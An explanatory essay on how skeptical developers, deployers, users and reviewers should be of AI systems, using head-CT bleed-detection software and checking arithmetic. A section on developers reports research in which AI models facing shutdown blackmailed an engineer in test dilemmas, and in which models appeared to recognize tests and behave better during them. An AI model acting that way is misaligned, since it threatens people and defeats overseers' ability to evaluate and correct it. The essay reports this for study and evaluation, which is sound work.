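# How skeptical of an AI system should its developers, deployers, users and reviewers be?

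## What does it mean to trust an AI system the right amount, and whose trust is at issue?

An AI system in everyday use is usually right but sometimes wrong, so the people around it have to decide how much of its output to check. More checking catches more errors but uses up the time the system should save. Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand, so that people check more on tasks the system does badly. The idea predates present-day AI and comes from human-factors research on how people work with machines such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. Skepticism, the everyday opposite of trust, combines three things that can vary separately: how likely a person thinks an error is, how much evidence they demand before acting, and how much they check.

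One example is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial hemorrhage, or ICH), which is an emergency. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images, also searches each scan. The software marks suspicious regions and can move flagged scans up the radiologist's list. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study across several centers, reports that the software found 95.91% of the bleeds and radiologists found 98.91%. On scans without a bleed, the software raised a false alarm 12.65% of the time, compared with 0.17% for radiologists. The software missed 45 bleeds, all of which radiologists caught, and it flagged all 12 that radiologists missed. A hospital would therefore have missed bleeds by either ignoring the software or relying on it alone.

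### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much research on trust in AI still uses a definition from *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention only if workload, time and other circumstances allow. Trustworthiness is whatever about the system makes it deserve trust, whether or not anyone has noticed.

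Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. Lee and See describe trust without reliance in operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Their example of trust without trustworthiness is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

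Reliance that outruns trust is harder to picture, and the best illustration is an experiment. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes 80 students who each completed eight simulated flights. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right 94% of the time. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges never did, and they put its accuracy at only about 82%. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed the aid 3.92 times out of six on average. On six more occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events, and students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. An estimate of 82% is hardly distrust, but someone who believes the gauges completely and the aid only mostly has no reason to side with the aid when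 they disagree. (The aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84.)

Similar gaps appear with current systems. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then changed their judgments about as much on the advice of either. They conclude that use is poor evidence of trust. A hospital can therefore learn little about what radiologists think of the CT software from a log of the flags they accepted.

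Some philosophers argue that genuine trust requires the other party to be able to show good will or honor a commitment. Software can do neither, so on their view people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be correct but reply that people treat AI systems as things to trust anyway, so the attitude exists and needs studying. Reliance is enough for discussing calibration, because a radiologist's expectation that software will flag a small bleed can be too high or too low whether or not the software is capable of good will.

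### What calibration requires

Lee and See describe calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. It tends to produce over-reliance, where people accept outputs they should have rejected. In Lee and See's example, the crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control while it flew the aircraft into a crash. Too little trust tends to produce under-reliance, where people reject or redo outputs they should have accepted. Operators at some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

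A correct overall level of trust is not enough. Lee and See add *resolution*, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust, and *specificity*, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and moments. Suppose the CT software reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which contain a bleed. At the error rates above, it would flag about 96 of the bleeds and, wrongly, about 114 of the 900 clean scans. Fewer than half of its flags would be right (96 out of 210), but only about 4 of the 790 unflagged scans would contain a bleed, so no single level of trust in the software suits both outputs. The software can also become less reliable when the patient moved during the scan, has recently had surgery, or lay in a scanner unlike those in the training data.

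Trust is an attitude, which makes it hard to measure, so researchers often measure reliance instead. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, reduces appropriate reliance to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The *catch rate* is the share of a system's errors that a checker detects and corrects. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.92 of 6 wrong recommendations, so they resisted about 35%. Neither rate means much alone, since a person who accepts everything scores perfectly on correct output but catches no errors.

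It can be hard to tell from radiologists' own accounts whether they trust an AI tool the right amount. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a commercial bleed detector. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% did when it conflicted with their first impression. This could be under-reliance, because radiologists who believe the software only when it agrees with them will not accept its correction when they have overlooked a bleed. Their distrust could also be justified, since only 18.5% found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, and a radiologist who knows that many flags are false has good reason to prefer their own reading. Radiologists can also disbelieve a flag and still look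 at the scan again, which may be all the software needs to achieve, but the survey did not measure whether they did.

### Automation bias

The best-studied cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka divides the resulting errors into commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist who reports a bleed because of a false flag makes a commission error, while one who skims an unflagged scan and misses a bleed makes an omission error.

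Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, regards an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures should not be applied to a working hospital, because the AI was simulated and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases.

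A related failing is complacency, in which people watch an automated process less closely than they should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects both novices and experts, and that practice alone does not cure it. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, only 6.2% of radiologists said they scrutinized a scan less after the software had marked it negative. That may be accurate, but it is a self-report on a professionally sensitive matter, and Skitka's students also relied on their aid more than their stated opinion of it would suggest.

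### Where the idea of calibration runs out

Calibrating trust in an AI system assumes that its outputs are right or wrong and that someone can eventually tell which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied calibration to problems it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks a decision aid for the faster path. The aid correctly identifies the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the aid about path length, but the decision was still bad because the aid answered a narrower question than the one the hiker faced. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration belongs in what decision theorists call a *small world*, where the options and outcomes are known in advance. In a *large world*,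 the user's goals may be unclear, and an AI system's advice can change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging the advice.

The objection limits where calibration applies but does not refute the core idea, as Benk and Sokol accept. Whether a scan shows blood is close to a small-world question, and later scans or surgery can often settle it. Deciding whether to operate on a frail patient because of that blood is a much larger question, and knowing the software's accuracy does not settle it.

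### The people around the system

Even for a small-world task, there is no single answer to how much people trust an AI. Everett and colleagues conclude that trust varies with the system, the person and the setting. They cite a survey of 48,340 people in which respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Average trust across countries ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, though people in different countries may also use such scales differently. A person's trust can also depend on what is at stake for them. For example, people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. A trusting disposition does not make someone a careless checker. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

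A person's job also matters, because it determines which decision their trust affects. The head-CT example follows a worked case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), but adds the tool's maker and buyer as separate roles.

| Role | Who holds it | In the head-CT example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A person or organization that builds or trains the system | The software company | Whether to release the tool, and for what uses |
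| Deployer | An organization that puts the system into service under its own responsibility | The hospital | Whether to buy it and where to switch it on |
| End user | A person who works with the outputs or gives the system tasks | The radiologist reading the scan | Whether to accept a flag, or the lack of one |
| Output reviewer | A person whose job is to check individual outputs or actions | The senior radiologist | Whether to overturn a reading |
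| System reviewer | An evaluator, auditor or regulator who judges the system as a whole | The outside evaluator | Whether to approve the tool |

The patient is the *decision subject*, the person the decision affects. Patients have the most to lose from a wrong reading and may never learn that software was involved.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) gave an early version of such a scheme in *Interpretable to Whom?*. Researchers at the time were asking whether machine-learning systems were interpretable, and the paper argued that the question is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. It distinguishes six roles. Creators build the system, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using the results. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.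 An executor mainly needs reasons for a particular output. A data-subject never sees an output, so they need information about how the system works and what data went into it. The researchers developed the scheme by discussing scenarios, without observing people at work, and found some cases hard to classify. They could not agree whether the executor in a medical case is the doctor who acts on the advice or the patient who consents to treatment.

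The scheme has no separate category for the hospital that buys the software, and it uses "examiner" for both a medical authority that audits a diagnostic system and a defense lawyer who challenges a single bail decision on appeal. The word "oversight" is just as broad. Gaube and colleagues, who arrange oversight in layers, use it for both a radiologist correcting one patient's report and a regulator withdrawing a tool's certification.

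Output reviewers and system reviewers need different evidence. The senior radiologist has to judge whether one reading of one scan is right. The software's average error rate can help the radiologist decide where to look hardest, but it cannot settle the case. The outside evaluator needs many scans to determine how often the software fails and on which patients. An evaluator might reasonably approve, as a second reader, software that finds 95.91% of bleeds, but the radiologist could not tell from that approval which patients are among the other 4%. A senior radiologist who catches a missed bleed learns that one reading was wrong, but very little about the error rate. If the software does badly on one model of scanner, someone would have to add up many cases to discover it.

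These are roles, and one person can hold several. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the radiologist who uses the software also overrides it when it errs. Senior radiologists audit diagnoses and belong to the group that can suspend the tool. Similarly, a programmer at an AI lab who writes code with the lab's own coding agent is both developer and end user. The programmer helps decide whether the agent is fit to release and, while using it, decides whether to keep a function it has just written. An agent that is fit for release can still have got that function wrong.

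## Should the right level of skepticism differ by role?

The case against tailoring skepticism to roles is that people with the same evidence about how often a system errs on a given task should hold the same belief about it, whatever their jobs, because the error rate is a fact about the system and the task. For example, a programmer who both develops and uses a coding agent has the same evidence in both roles. It would be odd for this programmer to put the error rate at 2% in the release meeting and at 10% when using the agent. Much the same applies to two people who have read the same test results.

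Philosophers call the principle behind this argument *uniqueness*, the thesis that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude toward a claim, but not all of them accept it. Wu (2023), in *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism*, describes two friends in a bookstore who find a sign that the second floor is closed. One believes it and wants to leave. The other points out that it is only eight o'clock and that the staff may have forgotten to take down yesterday's sign, and suggests going up to look. Neither seems irrational. Wu argues that two people with equally good evidence may rationally believe different things if the practical stakes are higher for one of them. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, likewise argues that people with the same evidence but different interests need not accept the same hypotheses.

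This dispute matters little for error rates, because Wu's defense concerns outright beliefs, such as the belief that the floor is closed, and leaves degrees of confidence aside. The two friends might agree that there is a 5% chance the sign is out of date and disagree only about whether 5% is small enough to leave without looking. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, since, as Wu notes, people generally recognize that how much information a person needs before acting varies with the occasion.

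### Belief, evidence and effort

The argument from shared evidence therefore covers only one of the three parts of skepticism, belief. It does not settle how much evidence to demand or how much to check.

How much evidence someone needs before acting on an AI system's output depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. Suppose a flag on a head CT scan has a probability *p* of being right, acting on a correct flag brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a false one does harm *H*. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, or when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 96 of the 210 flags were right, or 46%. Say that moving a real bleed up the radiologist's list is worth $2,000, while moving up a clean scan does $50 of harm by delaying other patients. (The dollar amounts here and below are fictional.) The threshold is then about 2%,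 well below 46%, so the flag is reason enough to move the scan up. For a surgeon, suppose operating on a real bleed is worth $50,000 and operating on a healthy patient does $100,000 of harm. The threshold rises to 67%, so the surgeon should not operate on the strength of the flag alone. The surgeon and the person who manages the list are therefore right to treat the flag differently, even if they agree on how likely it is to be correct.

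How much people check a system can differ just as widely from how much they trust it. A radiologist may consider the software excellent and still read every scan, because a missed bleed can kill the patient. Someone who thinks a chatbot is unreliable may not bother to check its suggestion for dinner.

### When a check pays

Whether to check an output is a matter of comparing two expected losses. Without a check, the expected loss is the error rate times the loss from an error. With a check, only the errors that the checker misses do harm, but the checker has to pay for the check. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple rule: a check pays when

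error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check.

Manufacturers use nearly the same arithmetic to decide whether to inspect incoming parts. The following figures, again fictional, apply it to four checks.

| Check | Errors reaching the checker | Catch rate | Loss per error | Average saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads a scan | 2% | 60% | $50,000 | $600 | $15 |
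| User rereads a drafted email | 2% | 80% | $20 | $0.32 | $1 |
| Senior radiologist rereads, after a first reader who catches 60% | 0.8% | 50% | $50,000 | $200 | $40 |
| Senior radiologist rereads, after a first reader who catches 95% | 0.1% | 50% | $50,000 | $25 | $40 |

The radiologist and the email user face the same error rate, and the email user is better at checking. But the radiologist gains $600 a scan by spending $15 on checking, while the email user would spend $1 to save 32 cents, so skipping the check would be a mistake only for the radiologist.

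The radiologist also doesn't need a precise error rate. Reading the scan is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.05%, so whether the software errs on 1% or 5% of scans would not change the decision. Precision matters more when the benefit of checking is close to the effort it takes. For the email, the break-even error rate is 6.25%, so a user who isn't sure whether the assistant's error rate is above or below that has a reason to find out.

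The rule leaves out the harm a checker can do. Suppose the radiologist wrongly overturns one correct result in 100, and each such mistake leads to $2,000 of needless follow-up. That adds about $20 a scan, more than the check costs. This is small compared with a saving of $600, but it could make a check not worth doing if the check saves only slightly more than it costs.

A check is also worthless if no result would change what the checker does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether AI models recognize this when they work with imperfect partners. The models could pay to audit a collaborator before relying on it, and in 32 of 74 scenarios the best choice was to skip the audit. In one, the audit cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. One of them saw the collaborator pass and then made the right choices, so its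 final decisions didn't reveal the earlier mistake. These stylized games were played by AI models and don't show how often people overcheck, but they do show that more checking is not automatically the cautious choice.

### How the inputs vary by role

People in different roles seldom have the same evidence about the error rate, so they are seldom obliged to agree. The software company can test its tool on thousands of scans for which specialists have already settled the answer. A radiologist examines each scan closely but learns the right answer for only some of them. If the software errs on 2% of scans, a radiologist who learns the right answer for 50 has a 36% chance of finding no errors among them. That radiologist might reasonably but wrongly conclude from experience that the software is close to perfect.

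Checking whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy gets harder as the system improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) analyzes how many cases with known answers an auditor needs for this check. If the auditor wants precision in proportion to the error rate, the minimum grows with the inverse square of that rate, so halving the errors quadruples the cases. No individual user will collect that many. Users of a very reliable system should therefore give the developer's or evaluator's figures more weight than their own memory, at least where the tests covered cases like theirs. The hospital should also share its results with the company, which may never have tested scans from the hospital's particular scanner. Disagreements that come from having different evidence should shrink as people share it.

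The same software has different error rates in different places because the mix of cases differs. In the example of 1,000 scans, a tenth contained a bleed, and about 4 of the 790 unflagged scans contained one. At the prices in the table, and with the same 60% catch rate, a radiologist who reads an unflagged scan saves about $150 on average. In a clinic where only 1% of scans contain a bleed, the software would miss one bleed for every 2,100 or so scans it left unflagged. The saving would drop to about $14, just below the $15 cost of reading the scan. This doesn't justify leaving scans unread, because the saving would be back above $140 if a missed bleed cost $500,000, and the calculation assumes that the software misses the same share of bleeds in both places. But a hospital cannot copy another hospital's checking policy just because they bought the same product.

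How long a check takes depends partly on what there is to look at. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. Working out whether there is a way through may take a long search, but checking a path that an AI has drawn takes a moment. A faulty path, however, does not prove that there is no way through. Similarly, when head CT software flags a spot on a scan, the radiologist may need only seconds to examine it, but checking an unflagged scan means reading all of it.

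The tool's design can also reduce the amount of checking needed. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six document tasks of the kind found in financial services on four AI models, and estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When the tool gave only its answers, the person had to review everything. When it also cited sources and stated its confidence, the person could start with the lowest-confidence answers and stop after reviewing 49% of the output. The error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations. Making the tool recheck its own work reduced the share only to 44% and more than doubled the running time compared with the plain tool.

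The study is small, and the 100% figure is largely a result of its method, because Ahuja lets reviewers sort the output only by stated confidence. The tools extracted fixed fields from fund documents with perfect accuracy but got only about 80% of account reconciliations right. A reviewer who knew about this difference could have skipped a lot of checking without any confidence scores. A deployer can learn about it more easily than someone who reviews one document at a time.

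Developers have a different cost advantage because one test can serve every later case. Spread over a million scans, a $500,000 study of the CT software costs 50 cents per scan, compared with $15 for a reading. At $50,000 per missed bleed, the study saves more than it costs if it prevents more than ten misses. A radiologist's check adds a cost for each scan, but it can catch an error on a scan unlike anything in the study.

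### When someone else also checks

The lower half of the table adds a second reader, a senior radiologist. If the first radiologist catches 60% of the software's errors, 0.8% of scans still contain an error when they reach the senior radiologist. Catching half of these saves an average of $200 a scan, well above the $40 that the second reading costs. If the first radiologist caught 95%, only 0.1% of scans would still contain an error, the second reading would save only $25 a scan, and rereading every scan would lose money.

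In that case it is better for the senior radiologist to reread a sample. A random sample would still lose $15 per scan if its only purpose were to catch errors, but the hospital also needs it to check whether the first reader really catches 95% of them, and still does after a software update. The senior radiologist can also choose scans that are more likely to contain an error. At these prices, a second reading is worth its cost whenever the remaining error rate exceeds 0.16%. The rate may well be that high for patients who moved during the scan, even if it isn't on average.

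How much the senior radiologist should check therefore depends on someone else's catch rate, and no one can read it off the job title or the software's accuracy. The same applies up and down the chain. If the developer cut the software's error rate from 2% to 0.1%, the first radiologist's saving would fall from $600 to $30. A developer who expects radiologists to catch most errors might decide that a further test isn't worth running, while the radiologists check lightly because they assume the developer ran it. Each decision would be sensible if the assumption behind it were true. (The table also assumes that the senior radiologist is as good at finding the errors a colleague missed as at finding any others, which is optimistic if both overlook the same faint bleeds.)

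### When the checker does not bear the loss

So far we have assumed that the person who does the check also bears the loss, but at work these are often different people. Suppose a missed bleed costs the hospital $50,000 and does $1,000 of damage to the radiologist's reputation. Reading the scan saves the radiologist $12 on average but takes $15 worth of effort, so a purely selfish radiologist would skip a check that is worth $600 to the hospital.

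Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of this conflict. A worker decides what share *d* of the work to hand to an AI and how hard to check what comes back. Let *w* be the worker's chance of getting a task right by hand, *a* the AI's chance, and *q* the share of the AI's errors that the worker detects. The chance of success is then

(1 − *d*)*w* + *da* + *d*(1 − *a*)*qw*.

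The first term is for work done by hand, the second is for work the AI gets right, and the last is for AI errors that the worker detects and redoes correctly. Suppose the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and the worker delegates everything and detects half of the AI's errors. The AI gets 65% right, the worker detects errors in another 17.5%, and three quarters of those come out right the second time, for a total of 78%, which is higher than either would achieve alone. With no checking, the success rate would be 65%. The worker has to detect at least 38% of the AI's errors to match the 75% they would get by hand.

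The worker also cares about effort, and this leads to sudden changes in behavior. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all of it or none. With Huang and colleagues' illustrative figures, a fast worker whose checking skill is just under 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. Just above 0.35, the worker delegates everything, detects about 35% of the AI's errors and succeeds 74% of the time. The saved effort makes up for the lower success rate for the worker but not for the employer, who is slightly worse off with the better checker in this narrow range.

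The shift from checked to unchecked delegation is more gradual in the basic model. Each additional bit of checking finds less than the one before, so less skilled workers check less, and below a certain skill level they don't check at all. The shift becomes abrupt if the first few minutes of a check achieve little or take a lot of effort. A lawyer who must find and read a whole judgment to learn whether the AI described it correctly gains nothing from doing a tenth of the work. In variants of the model with this feature, workers either check seriously or not at all, so a small difference in skill can separate a careful checker from someone who passes on whatever the AI produces.

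The employer can lose a lot when a worker delegates without checking, even if the worker knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. Consider a worker of middling speed who checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. On the same illustrative figures, working by hand gives the worker a payoff of 2.0 and the employer 6.75, while unchecked delegation gives the worker 3.1 and the employer 4.9. Delegating reduces the chance of success by ten percentage points, which lowers the worker's payoff by 1.4 and the employer's by 2.6. The effort saved adds 2.5 to the worker's payoff but only 0.75 to the employer's. Automation bias plays no part in this, and better information about the AI would not help, since the worker already has it.

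A more accurate AI can leave an employer worse off. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who is fast but checks poorly switches from working by hand to delegating. The AI is still less accurate than the worker, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding workers for checking shrinks the range of workers for whom this happens, provided the employer can observe it. Training workers to check better usually helps more per unit of improvement than training them to work faster.

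The model shows that such harm is possible but does not estimate how common it is, and the paper's data add little. They come from one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the expert labels on 44.7% of cases without the AI and 39.5% with it, a decline of two X-rays, while the AI alone matched 36.8%. The analysis also excludes cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, because the model cannot represent them, although this is one of the main ways checking goes wrong.

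Private interests can also lead people to rely too little on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI recommendations. They all knew that a personnel specialist's ratings would guide who got better-paid work, and that the specialist had been told to consider only accuracy. Some also learned that the specialist would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose use of the AI stayed private, and their final accuracy was 76.4% instead of 79.1%. They accepted fewer recommendations without becoming more discerning about which to accept. Their worry had some basis, because when Almog later had workers rate one another, they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A hospital that logs how often each radiologist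 agrees with the software could unintentionally have a similar effect.

### How to judge whether someone relied well

If the right amount of checking varies this much, a hospital needs some way to tell whether a radiologist checked the right amount. Fok and Weld call the usual standard, accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, *outcome-graded* reliance, and object to judging people on things they could not have known. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under this standard accepting the recommendation would be appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Or suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure of the answer should follow the AI, but whenever the AI is wrong, following it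 would count as over-reliance under the outcome standard.

They prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, which asks whether the person followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would. The answer depends on what the person knew. A hospital manager may know only the software's record. A radiologist also has the scan, and may know that the software is much more trustworthy when it raises no flag than when it raises one. Two people can therefore treat the same output differently and both meet the standard. The standard also requires people to know how accurate they are, because someone who overrates their own accuracy will reject advice they should have taken.

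Good reliance does not guarantee good results under either standard. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, and otherwise they do the task themselves. Their reliance is nearly faultless by the outcome standard, but Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so Avery ends up at 82% and Blake at 55%. Fok and Weld would rather researchers measured how well the person and AI perform together. This goes a little too far for anyone who manages reviewers, because a reviewer's catch rate over several hundred cases is an outcome measure that can show the reviewer is missing most of the errors, even though it cannot show whether any one decision was reasonable.

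A person can also accept the right number of AI outputs but the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this failure from accepting too many or too few. It considers only cases where the AI disagrees with the person's own first judgment, and defines reliance as the share of these in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose by having to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the gap between the two, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of what the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better.

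Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree on 100 scans. The software is right on 40 and the radiologist on 60, and the scans contain enough information to tell who is right in each case. Ignoring the software would give 60 correct results, and perfect choices would give 100. The radiologist sides with the software on 50 scans and is right on 25 of them. With 35 correct results from the other 50, the total is 60, no better than ignoring the software. Someone who also sided with the software 50 times but chose the best cases for it would get 90 right. So following the software too often accounts for 10 of the radiologist's 40 errors, and choosing the wrong cases accounts for the other 30. Telling this radiologist to trust the software less would address the smaller problem.

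Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably exaggerates this, because it gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight about the particular questions in the experiment, and no real person could discriminate that well. A second analysis, which groups similar cases to limit the hindsight, supported the same conclusion.

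The two losses need different remedies, though the remedies overlap. Publishing the software's accuracy should mainly help people who rely on it too much or too little overall, while people who accept the wrong outputs need help telling good outputs from bad. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's advice. Those who saw the AI's overall accuracy were better at telling good advice from bad than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. But the AI was so much better at the task than the participants that every group would have done better by always following it. They therefore had little to gain from judging its advice case by case.

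## What should developers doubt about the systems they build?

A developer's mistake can reach every user of a system. If the company behind the head CT software wrongly concludes that it works on patients who have just had brain surgery, every hospital that buys it takes on the error. The company is also best placed to avoid the mistake. A hospital can do little more than run the software, but the company's engineers can change one detail of a scan to see whether the result changes, search the training data, compare the software with last month's version and inspect its internal calculations.

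Developers also have strong reasons to read their results favorably. They may have promised a release date, or spent a year on a design they want to succeed. Even a team with no deadline or stake in the outcome can miss problems, because the people who build a system often write its tests too. A situation that nobody on the team thought of will then be missing from both the training data and the tests.

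Developers should be more doubtful about what a test score implies for cases they didn't test than about the score itself. The software may really find 95.91% of the bleeds in a test set and still do worse on other cases.

### Fixes that work only on the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible, and some models did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on similar dilemmas. About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%.

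On that test, the problem looked almost solved. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much.

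The researchers got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data by training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model also did better on an older version of the broader audit. This is stronger evidence of a general change because the training conversations didn't look much like the test. A maker of CT software could apply the same logic by retraining the software on bleeds it missed at one hospital and testing it on scans from another.

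These experiments used older models, and Anthropic both trained the models and ran the audits. The company's later assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Developers also can't tell how broadly a fix will apply just by reading the training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they had earlier trained on documents describing different principles.

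### Tests that measure something else

Some developers try to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check the result with an exam on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The low exam scores showed only that the models no longer gave the answers, and a different prompt or further training might bring the answers back. Test scores can also mislead because some models recognize tests and behave better in them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on methods for studying models from the inside, gives this as a possible explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's good scores.

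An automated grader can share the faults of the system it grades. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's behavior-scoring model to select training examples, the results were even worse than the 15% above. The researchers suspect that the grader, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in these dilemmas.

The standard safeguard is a *held-out test*, a set of cases that developers keep out of training. The test becomes less reliable each time they use it to make a choice. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the CT software, each of which finds 95% of bleeds, and tests them all on the same 400 bleeds. The best score will probably be about 97%, by luck alone. If the company releases that version and advertises its score, hospitals will expect it to miss 3% of bleeds, but it will miss 5%. The company can avoid this by scoring the chosen version once more, on scans it didn't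 use to make the choice.

Running several tests helps less than it seems to if the tests share a weakness. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that combining such evidence is one of the hardest judgments in AI safety. If three tests each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw and they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If whatever defeats one test also defeats the others, the figure stays at 20%. Developers who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 25, even though they reported every test correctly.

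Bowkis and colleagues also point out that developers can't measure how a very capable AI would behave if it could do serious harm, which is the property they care about most. Putting the AI in that position would be too dangerous, so developers rely on indirect measures and have to judge how much these reveal. The CT company has an easier task because it can eventually learn which patients had a bleed.

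### Failures hidden in the average

The multi-center study of bleed detection covered about 1,100 bleeds, of which the software missed 45. Suppose 55 of the bleeds were in patients with recent surgery and the software missed 22 of them. It would then find 60% of bleeds in these patients and 98% in everyone else, but the overall detection rate would still be 95.91%. Developers can look for such gaps by breaking down errors by scanner, age, type of bleed and other factors.

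This kind of analysis can miss real weaknesses and suggest false ones. If the software misses 10% of bleeds on one scanner, but the test includes only 20 bleeds from it, the developer has a 12% chance of seeing no misses. And a developer who examines 40 groups, each with a 5% chance of looking unusually bad by luck, should expect two false alarms. A bad result in a subgroup is therefore a reason to collect more scans of that kind, and a good result in a small subgroup provides little reassurance.

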